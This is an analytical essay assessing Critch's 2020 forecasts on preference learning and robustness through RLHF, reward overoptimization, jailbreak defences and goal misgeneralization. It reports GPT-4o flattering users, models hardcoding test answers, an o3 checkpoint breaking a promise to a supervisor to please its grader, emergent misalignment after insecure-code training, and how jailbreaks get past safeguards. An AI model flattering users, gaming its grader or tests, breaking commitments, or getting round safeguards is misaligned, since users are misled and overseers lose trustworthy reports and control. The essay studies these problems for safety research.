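Large AI companies now train their chatbots partly on evidence of what people like. This seems to clearly support the forecast by Critch, who gave preference learning a neglect score of 1 for 2020 and predicted 0 for 2030. His forecast relied on steady demand from advertisers. Preference learning's use in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, was newer, but he thought that was only because reinforcement learning had been a small field. If another training method became dominant, he expected preference learning for it to follow soon after.

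A fall of one point is too small to check, but the two scores rest on the claims that progress was already nearly sufficient in 2020 and that commercial demand would drive the remaining progress. The first claim holds only if preference learning didn't need to do very much. The second describes the years since 2022 well but the earlier years poorly.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of preference learning that made chatbots useful. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text and usually also trained on example answers. They have the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is best. Most people find this easier than scoring an answer out of ten, and much easier than writing a rule for what makes an answer good.

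The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits the choices people made. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired contests. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. Then e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 1/1.22, or 82%. The penalty for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.20 and training barely changes the scores. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.70, and training pushes A's score down and B's up about four and a half times as hard. Only the gap between the scores matters, so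 scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Training also fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, which makes RLHF a crude voting rule.

Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score highly. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts it, the objective combines a proxy reward for human preferences with a penalty for distance from the original model. For each answer, the model's reward is

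score − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B were the only possible answers and the original model gave each half the time. With β at 1, the best strategy is to give A 82% of the time. With β at 0.5 it is 95%, and as β approaches zero the model should give A every time. Developers include the penalty because the reward model learned from answers fairly close to the original model's. Its scores for very different text can be badly wrong, and an optimizer will find the text for which they are wrong in its favor.

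### Safety researchers built the early method

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered simulating the human judge with an algorithm, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

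*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the clip closer to what they wanted. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these comparisons, without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip. The comparisons took less than an hour of one person's time.

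Christiano wanted a working basic method so that researchers could move on to the harder problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't judge well. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to go on to "debate," in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both thought language models were the most important place to try this. A 2017 prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up, and Christiano hoped to have a better version in the first half of 2018. Irving's team finished its first language-model project in 2019.

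Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported much stronger results in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, two months before Critch published his ranking. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to summarize online posts. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

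OpenAI then applied the method to the wide range of tasks its customers requested. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, which was trained on examples and rankings from about 40 contractors. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used nearly the same method with conversations as training data.

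By then product work had taken over, but the people who made the method practical were mostly worried about the long-term dangers of AI. This counts against the claim that companies would have developed it anyway. After ChatGPT's release, one critic of RLHF argued that no capabilities-focused laboratory except OpenAI and Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and that Anthropic hardly counted because many of the same people worked there. This is slightly overstated, since DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human judgments, in September 2022. But the senior researcher on Sparrow was Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI.

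Christiano never doubted that somebody would develop RLHF eventually. He also thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. If he was right about that, companies had a cheaper way to satisfy their customers, and the commercial pressure to learn preferences from comparisons was weaker in 2022 than Critch's argument suggests. It became strong once everyone could see a working product. (Whether RLHF also sped up the race between companies is a separate dispute.)

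Commercial incentives explain the spread of RLHF better than its invention. They also imply different career advice at different times. A safety researcher who took up the subject in 2017 may have brought a method forward by years, but by 2023 many others were already doing the same work.

### Fewer human ratings

Three changes then reduced the role of human raters. The first made their comparisons easier to use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalized objective has a known best solution, as in the example with two answers, so developers can work backward from how far a model has moved to the scores that would justify the move. An answer's implied score is β × ln(new probability / original probability), plus a constant that cancels out when comparing two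 answers to the same prompt. In the example with β at 0.5, moving A from 50% to about 95% implies the same 1.5-point gap between A and B that the reward model started with. Developers put these implied scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

AI systems also began to do some of the judging. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described an early version in *Constitutional AI*. They gave a language model written principles, had it choose the less harmful of two answers, and trained a reward model on those choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they mainly wrote the principles.

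The third change dispensed with opinions altogether where it could. If a math problem has a known answer, or a program has to pass a set of tests, software can award the reward. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from Tülu 3, an open model released by the nonprofit Ai2 in November 2024. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a discussion between Lambert and another researcher who had worked on Ai2's models, follows the change through the best-documented systems:

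| Year | Example | Training after the model has learned to predict text |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Human-written examples, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against it |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | Several rounds of RLHF, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety |
| 2024 | Tülu 3 | Examples, direct preference optimization, then verifiable rewards |
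| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, driven mainly by large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | About six specialist models, each trained for its own domain and then merged into one |

Direct preference optimization largely disappeared from the leading training recipes after DeepSeek-R1, although Ai2 kept it for Olmo 3 in late 2025. Lambert guessed that companies still use some human preference data but rely much more on synthetic data. He said they also still use reward models, but no longer as the main target of reinforcement learning.

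The change matters more because this stage of training has grown so much. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that reinforcement learning and other late-stage training rose from 5% to 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. The estimated share for initial training on text fell from 67% to 7%. The estimate doesn't separate training on automatically checkable tasks from other late-stage training, and Lambert notes that developers rely heavily on AI graders where no automatic check exists.

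### What human judgments still do in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current training mix in unusual detail. Beam is a large language model that anyone can download. Reflection AI trained one specialist version on work such as coding, mathematics and web searches, and another for safety, accuracy, following instructions and helpfulness. It then combined the two into a single model.

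The second specialist learned from automatic checks, AI judges applying written criteria, and reward models that the company had calibrated against human opinion. Some of the automatic rewards encouraged behavior people plainly want, such as not bluffing. The company gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering raised the model's expected score only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Of the test questions that Beam declined at its lowest reasoning setting, it answered 41% wrongly at its highest setting before this training and 12% afterward.

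Helpfulness in open-ended conversation has no such check, so Reflection AI still treated human judgment as the final authority. Every two weeks, it collected new ratings of answers to 200–300 prompts. Five people compared each pair of answers and also rated nine qualities, including correctness, tone and focus. The company used the results to calibrate two AI judges, one that measured progress and one that supplied the reward. The number of human ratings was small compared with the company's main reinforcement-learning campaign, which generated over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks.

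One set of human ratings would not have been enough, because what people wanted from the model kept changing as it improved. Raters of early versions cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the request. Later versions usually covered everything, and raters began to care more about whether the answer stayed on the subject.

By the end, the AI judge agreed with the human ratings at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. It predicted that people would prefer Beam's answers to those of GLM-5.2, a rival model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred them 56.3% of the time. Beam shows that the techniques for learning ordinary conversational preferences have become quite good, at least while people keep checking them. But it is only one model, and it doesn't show how the larger closed companies divide their training.

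### Was the needed progress made?

Popularity alone doesn't earn a neglect score of 0, and some of the faults that researchers knew about in 2020 are still there.

Stiennon and colleagues had already found one of them. When they trained a summarizer harder and harder against their reward model, people's opinion of the summaries first rose and then fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Real human ratings would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones to copy its judgments. They found that the true gain from reinforcement learning followed the formula

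gain = d × (p − q × ln d)

where d measures how far the model has moved from the original, and p and q depend on the reward model. The gain rises at first, peaks and then declines, even though the reward model's own scores go on rising. Larger reward models and more data put off the decline.

Engineers were still running into the same problem in 2026. Reflection AI's first recipe for teaching Beam helpfulness made early progress and then collapsed as Beam exploited the reward model. The second recipe stalled, and the third worked after the company switched to stronger judges and fixed the exploits it found. The company also had to subtract points for length because the reward model scored longer answers too highly. In another part of the training, Beam learned to ask users for missing information and then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversation, so the company added two more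 graders to stop it.

Automatic checks also had loopholes. When only software checked whether Beam had obeyed a formatting instruction, the model learned to pass the check without properly doing what the user had asked. Reflection AI therefore required an AI judge to approve the answer too. All this suggests that developers can manage over-optimization if they keep looking for it, but have not solved it.

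OpenAI failed to catch a similar fault before release. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

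A reward based on thumbs-up ratings is close to the consumer modeling that Critch expected. The episode also shows that commercial incentives can lead a company to correct a failure within days of the public noticing it. These incentives may be weaker when users enjoy the flattery and nobody complains.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

More worryingly, a model might learn to seek the grader's approval itself. It would behave well whenever the grader rewards good behavior, so ordinary tests could not distinguish it from a model that had learned what people want. Training on more situations might not help, because both models would earn high rewards in those too.

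In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its users. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that the grader rewarded in its documents, the model was following the grader over the users. They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and in most cases it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please.

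They then applied it to four stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more on average, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, the results changed much less between versions. That makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

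In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed to break that promise to complete the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. It did so 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want finished tasks. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%.

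The evidence is limited because the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and because the released o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. The effect may also depend on how a company trains its models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is a much smaller project with a simpler recipe, so its training may not have gone far enough to produce the effect, or the o3 result may not be general.

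The milder behavior is easier to find. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended shortcuts to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Højmark and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on tests became more sensitive to what they had read about the grader. In one of OpenAI's open models, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

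If an agent trained on a learned reward ends up pursuing the grader's approval, preference learning has failed. A defender of Critch's forecast could object that most of the evidence above is not about preference learning, since the o3 run rewarded capability and unit tests don't measure what people want. But the spread of verifiable rewards makes the problem more pressing, because companies now do much more reinforcement learning, and much of it rewards results that are only part of what people want.

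### Predicting what training will reinforce

Researchers made progress on the underlying problem by working out how training spreads habits that nobody meant to reward. In evolution, a trait can spread through a population because it tends to occur alongside whatever selection favors. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that an equation from evolutionary biology that describes this process also closely tracks the traits of language models during reinforcement learning.

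Reflection AI put a similar idea to practical use. It measured how often a habit appeared before reinforcement learning and how much better than the alternatives its reward was. In the company's equation, the log-odds of the habit change at a rate proportional to

g × π × (1 − π)

where π is the share of answers that show the habit and g is its advantage in reward. A habit with a positive g spreads, and one with a negative g dies out. The middle of the process is the fastest. With the same advantage, a habit in 1% of answers gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one in half of them, so a bad habit can look harmless early on. The company used these forecasts to change its rewards before habits such as excessive formatting took hold. Across 318 training runs, predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with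 0.46 for a simpler method.

The same approach might eventually explain reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, since thinking about the grader helps in every environment while most other tricks help in only a few. In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, in which van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They wanted to replace mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that researchers can test.

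The people doing this work again include many safety researchers, some outside the companies whose models they study. But companies are more involved than they were in RLHF in 2017. OpenAI supplied the o3 versions and several of the researchers, and Reflection AI had its own product to fix.

Whether preference learning is on course for a score of 0 therefore depends on what Critch thought it was needed for. If it was needed to learn what consumers like well enough to sell them a product, companies had largely done that by 2026, and his forecast is on track. He probably meant something close to this, because he saw little use for the area in preventing extinction. If AI systems need to act on people's wishes even when a grader would reward something else, a score of 0 looks far too optimistic for 2030, and his score of 1 was already too low in 2020.

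### What would settle the question

Company records from before InstructGPT appeared in 2022 could help show whether companies would have developed RLHF unprompted. If a product team with no safety researchers was already training language models on human comparisons, that would support Critch. If product teams had considered the idea and dropped it as too expensive, the safety researchers probably made a real difference. Adoption after ChatGPT is very weak evidence either way, since by then any company could copy a proven method.

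A better future test is whether companies fix a fault that customers like, such as flattery. If a company trains flattery out before journalists or regulators complain, even though users then give lower ratings or spend less time with the product, commercial incentives lead companies to fix more faults than Critch's opponents expected.

Progress on the technical problem is easier to measure. Researchers could repeat the test by Højmark and colleagues on several generations of released, safety-trained models from different companies. The forecast of 0 would be credible if the pull toward the grader shrank as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. So far, the published results for large models come mostly from a single o3 run that had no safety training.

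## Robustness: do models behave as intended in new situations?

Critch forecast that the neglect score of out-of-distribution robustness would fall from 3 in 2020 to 1 in 2030, because companies cannot sell a product that works only in the laboratory. However, he thought robustness in reinforcement learning had been somewhat neglected, and he credited some of the recent improvement there to growing interest in AI safety.

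His definition covered any risk that arises when a system's surroundings change between training and testing, between testing and release, or as a released system gets beyond the developer's control. That includes at least three problems, and companies have different incentives to solve each. A model may make more mistakes when its inputs change. People may search for inputs that get it to do harm. Or the model may remain just as capable in a new situation but pursue a goal nobody intended. Companies have made a lot of progress on the mistakes, but they guard against misuse very unevenly and still cannot reliably predict which unintended goals a model will pick up.

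### Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

In 2020, much of the evidence on robustness came from image models. Researchers typically trained a model on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, and then tested it on pictures from elsewhere. Taori and colleagues (2020) compared many such models on seven other collections, which included sketches, video frames and household objects in odd positions. One popular model, ResNet-101, made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet's test pictures.

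Taori and colleagues also found that accuracy on the new pictures rises predictably with accuracy on ImageNet. The relationship is close to a straight line after converting each accuracy p to its log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 50% to 73% counts about as much as going from 90% to 96%. The line helps separate robustness from general skill. For example, if the line predicts that a model with 76% on ImageNet will get 50% on the sketches, and the model gets 65%, it has 15 points of "effective robustness," or improvement that its ordinary accuracy doesn't explain. Effective robustness was hard to produce, and techniques that helped with artificially altered pictures often did little for natural ones.

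A large improvement came a few months after Critch's post with CLIP, a model that could label ImageNet pictures without being trained on ImageNet's examples. Radford and colleagues (2021) described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. To label a photograph, CLIP compares it with the names of the possible categories and picks the closest match. With this method, CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the seven other collections by up to 75%. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes CLIP as the first model of its kind to come close to human robustness on a wide range of these tests, though with somewhat lower ordinary accuracy.

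Radford and colleagues then used CLIP's internal features to train a classifier on ImageNet examples. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years by other means. Average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly, so a developer who looked only at the ImageNet score would have overestimated the improvement. Accuracy dropped by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 2.8 on sketches, and rose clearly only on a collection whose makers had closely copied how ImageNet was built.

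The captions don't seem to have made CLIP robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this by training models on ImageNet pictures with captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, and far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's training pictures were more varied. If so, some of the gap may have closed because fewer of the test pictures were unfamiliar to CLIP. That is still useful to a customer, but it provides less reassurance about situations that appear nowhere on the internet.

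This part of the record supports Critch. Companies had a strong incentive to collect broader data because it made their models better at almost everything, and it also made them more robust. There is also little evidence that labeling sketches more accurately reduced the risk of human extinction.

### Resistance to deliberate misuse

People who want help making a weapon can keep changing their request until a model complies. Researchers call a successful attempt a "jailbreak," or a "universal jailbreak" if the same approach works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Companies train models to refuse such requests, but this training alone is fairly easy to get around. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks worked on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no other protection.

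Anthropic added two classifiers, separate AI models that sort text into categories. One checked users' requests and the other checked Claude's answers. To train them, the company wrote principles for which content to allow (recipes for mustard, for example) and which to block (recipes for mustard gas). Claude then produced many examples of both, in different languages and styles. Anthropic also trained the classifiers on harmless requests so they would not block too much.

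With the classifiers in place, 4.4% of the jailbreaks worked, a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of working, 16 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and getting one answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic therefore also invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got it to answer at least one of eight forbidden questions spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

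The test was harder on the classifiers than ordinary use would be. Participants could see from an automated grader when they were succeeding, which a real attacker could not do, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a successor that needs less computing power. A simple detector screens every conversation using the model's internal activity. If it flags one, a stronger classifier examines the request and answer together. Checking them together had more than halved the number of successful attacks in human testing, but doing so for every conversation increased computing use by 50%.

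| | First classifiers, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Human testing | About 3,700 hours in the public trial | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The lower cost and the drop in wrongful refusals are impressive. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random, averaging one per 3,700 hours, they would still have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours.

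The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Jailbreaking had become harder, though. For requests about biological weapons, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated jailbreaking method that worked against the best-defended systems. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's testers then got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

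The institute's most useful finding for Critch's forecast is that more capable models aren't automatically harder to misuse. Differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much work its developer had put into them. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and even the best-protected models usually had much weaker safeguards outside biology. CLIP's robustness came with better general training, but developers have to work on resistance to misuse separately, and some have hardly started.

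Critch's argument about commercial incentives works less well here because the main victims of misuse aren't the customers and may never use the product. Someone who uses Claude for chemistry homework gains very little from a filter against chemical weapons, and notices it only when it blocks a harmless question. Anthropic built its classifiers because its safety policy required adequate safeguards before it released more dangerous models, and governments have also pushed for stronger safeguards.

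These pressures can conflict. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and the US government intervened. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier that stopped the technique over 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had not unlocked any unusual ability. Five weeks after restoring access, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Customers wanted fewer interruptions, which is the improvement a market can be relied on to supply. Anthropic also said that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

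### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

A model can also fail without an attacker or any loss of skill. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game where a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent got 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

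The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same points on every training level, so scores from those levels couldn't show which goal the agent had learned. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Critch's co-author Krueger worked on the project.

More varied training helped. Di Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly more often for each one, and the agents became less likely to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a follow-up at DeepMind led by Shah, reported that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train agents that went for coins anywhere.

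The solution is easy only for a developer who already knows that the coin's position matters. Real tasks have too many features that never vary in training for a developer to vary them all. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reported that another agent learned to seek the coin after practicing on the changed levels without receiving any rewards there. This method doesn't require guessing which feature will change, but it does require access to the new situation, which a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have yet.

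For Christiano, the central question in robustness research was how to check during training that a system would still behave well later. CoinRun supports him against the view that recognizing harm is the harder part, because anybody watching the agent run past the coin can see the mistake immediately. The researchers needed a reason to move the coin before they relied on the agent.

### When one bad habit spreads

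*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger failure than the one in CoinRun, this time in a large language model. A skeptic in 2021 could have expected such models to avoid these mistakes because they learn from much more varied data than a small game provides. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

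They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. The researchers trained a second model on insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned.

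What the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them seems to matter. The comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that bad code damages a model in general. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found patterns inside the model that corresponded to kinds of character, and one "toxic persona" pattern influenced the effect especially strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behavior.

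In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training schedules could teach a model one narrow task equally well while leaving it less misaligned elsewhere. They found no strong case of this. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions, which helps explain how training on one subject can affect a model's behavior on others.

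Zhang and colleagues also made some progress on Christiano's question. They found that a model's internal activity as it read a test question, before the harmful training, could help predict how aligned its answers to that question would be after the training. Developers might one day use such signals to decide where to look for problems. But the prediction covers only known test questions and a kind of training already known to be harmful, and predicting an effect that nobody has thought to test for is much harder.

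These experiments show that a developer can check a model thoroughly on the task it was trained for and learn almost nothing about what else has changed. Their practical importance is easy to overstate, though, since few companies would knowingly train an assistant to sabotage its users' code, and the damage seems easy to repair once somebody notices it. o3's tendency to seek a grader's approval, which Højmark and colleagues measured, is a related danger, and more varied training may make it worse.

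### How much of this the market supplied

Companies provided the kinds of robustness their customers could see. A customer notices when a model misreads a sketch or fails on an unusual request, and can buy from another company. Misuse mostly hurts other people, and an unintended goal may not become apparent until long after the sale. Critch had made the same point about side effects, arguing that harm to outsiders is harder to prevent than harm to users. That argument is also a good reason to expect companies to do too little about robustness.

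The work on unintended goals came largely from people who were already worried about advanced AI. Some of them, including Shah, worked at large companies, so the work of researchers can't be cleanly separated from that of the market. Still, the safety community's role is consistent with Critch's remark that AI safety had helped make robustness in reinforcement learning less neglected, though it does not fit well with his forecast that progress would be purely commercial.

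His neglect score of 1 for 2030 therefore seems likely to be right only if "robustness" mainly means accuracy. The score looks too low for the area as he defined it. Every system the UK institute had tested by late 2025 was vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, and nobody has a general way to find out during training what goals a model will pursue later.

The helpfulness score of 1 is harder to judge. Critch objected that robustness research leaves lawmakers less time to prepare, but the UK AI Security Institute argues that safeguards can give society more time. If the most capable models refuse to help with biological weapons, governments can strengthen their defenses before malicious users can get that help cheaply elsewhere. The delay may be short, since the institute estimated that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best private ones, and users can cheaply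 remove a downloaded model's safeguards. A few months of protection against a pandemic weapon still seems to deserve a score above 1, unless the safeguards also lead companies to release dangerous models they would otherwise have kept back.

Critch's score is defensible as a judgment about the field in 2020. He was advising people on whether to join it, and researchers who spent that year improving ImageNet classifiers probably did little to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano was arguing that the underlying problem was important. Later results suggest that it is, but they don't show that the field of 2020 was a good place to work on it.

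### Tests that could change the verdict

The UK institute could name each company and publish how many expert hours it takes to break its newest model for several kinds of misuse. If the weakest companies caught up without a legal requirement or a public scandal, commercial incentives would deserve more credit than this section gives them. If they caught up only after governments intervened, Critch's forecast about neglect might still come true by 2030, though not for the reason he gave.

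A fair test of whether researchers can predict unintended goals would require them to commit to predictions before training begins. One team would receive the original model and the planned training data, then predict which unrelated behaviors will change and by how much. Another team would train the model and choose the test situations without telling the first. If such predictions became reliable for the large models that companies release, a neglect score of 1 would be believable. Success on situations that both teams already knew about would be weak evidence, because a failure is easy to predict once someone has said what will change in the test.

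## Did better alignment reduce risk or only speed up release?

Critch's scores of 1 for preference learning and robustness depend on how companies decide when to release an AI system. In 2020, he and Christiano assumed different rules for that decision. The same safety research achieves almost nothing under Critch's rule and quite a lot under Christiano's.

### Two rules for releasing a product

Critch thought that a company releases a product once it is reliable enough, and that little else affects the date. Suppose the company requires a reliability of 10, and reliability starts at 0 and grows by 1 a month. The product comes out in month 10. If outside researchers add 4 points at the start, the product comes out in month 6 with the same reliability, and lawmakers have four fewer months to prepare for it.

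Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose this company releases its product when reliability and other quality add up to 40, and that reliability grows by 1 point a month and other quality by 3. Without the extra research, the company releases in month 10, with reliability at 10 and other quality at 30. The research adds 4 points of reliability, so the company releases in month 9, with reliability at 13 and other quality at 27. The public gets a product that is 3 points more reliable, and lawmakers lose only a month.

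Both rules belong to a family in which the company gives a point of reliability w times as much weight as a point of other quality. With the growth rates above, the research brings release forward by 4w / (w + 3) months and raises reliability at release by 12 / (w + 3) points.

| Weight on reliability | Release with the extra research | Reliability at release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else counts (Critch) | Month 6 | 10 |
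| 9 | Month 7 | 11 |
| 1 (Christiano) | Month 9 | 13 |
| 0 | Month 10 | 14 |

Every row assumes that, without the safety research, the company would have released the product in month 10 with a reliability of 10. Critch called reliability a "strongly dominant" factor and treated it as the only one for simplicity, so the second row may be closer to his actual view. The last row describes a company that releases on a date set by its rivals, however unreliable the product is. Safety research does the most good in that case, which counts against the view that reckless competition makes such research pointless.

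The arithmetic is incomplete for existential safety because "reliability" may not include the failures that could kill people, and the lost months matter only if somebody would have used them.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the obvious case to check because RLHF helped turn a language model into a product for the general public. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF, arguing that the method added little to companies' profits at the time. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

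Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum, thought the damage was much greater. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

These estimates are closer than they sound, because Christiano's few days were for one person's contribution, while Habryka was estimating the effect of an entire product. Habryka used a very broad definition of AI investment, which put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion and made his $10 billion only 2–5% of it. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He then estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks, because he expected the $10 billion to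 go more directly into building AGI and thought there was some chance that the race would matter enormously.

Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about what would have happened anyway. Christiano thought that people had been underestimating language models since GPT-3 and would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought the team that built ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without his help. In his view, technology depends mostly on fundamentals, such as how capable the underlying models are. Habryka gave much more weight to particular people and products. ChatGPT fits Critch's rule quite well if Habryka was right that the lack of RLHF had been holding back a commercial chatbot. But Christiano thought the free and convenient chat window mattered more, and if so, better alignment was just one of several qualities that contributed.

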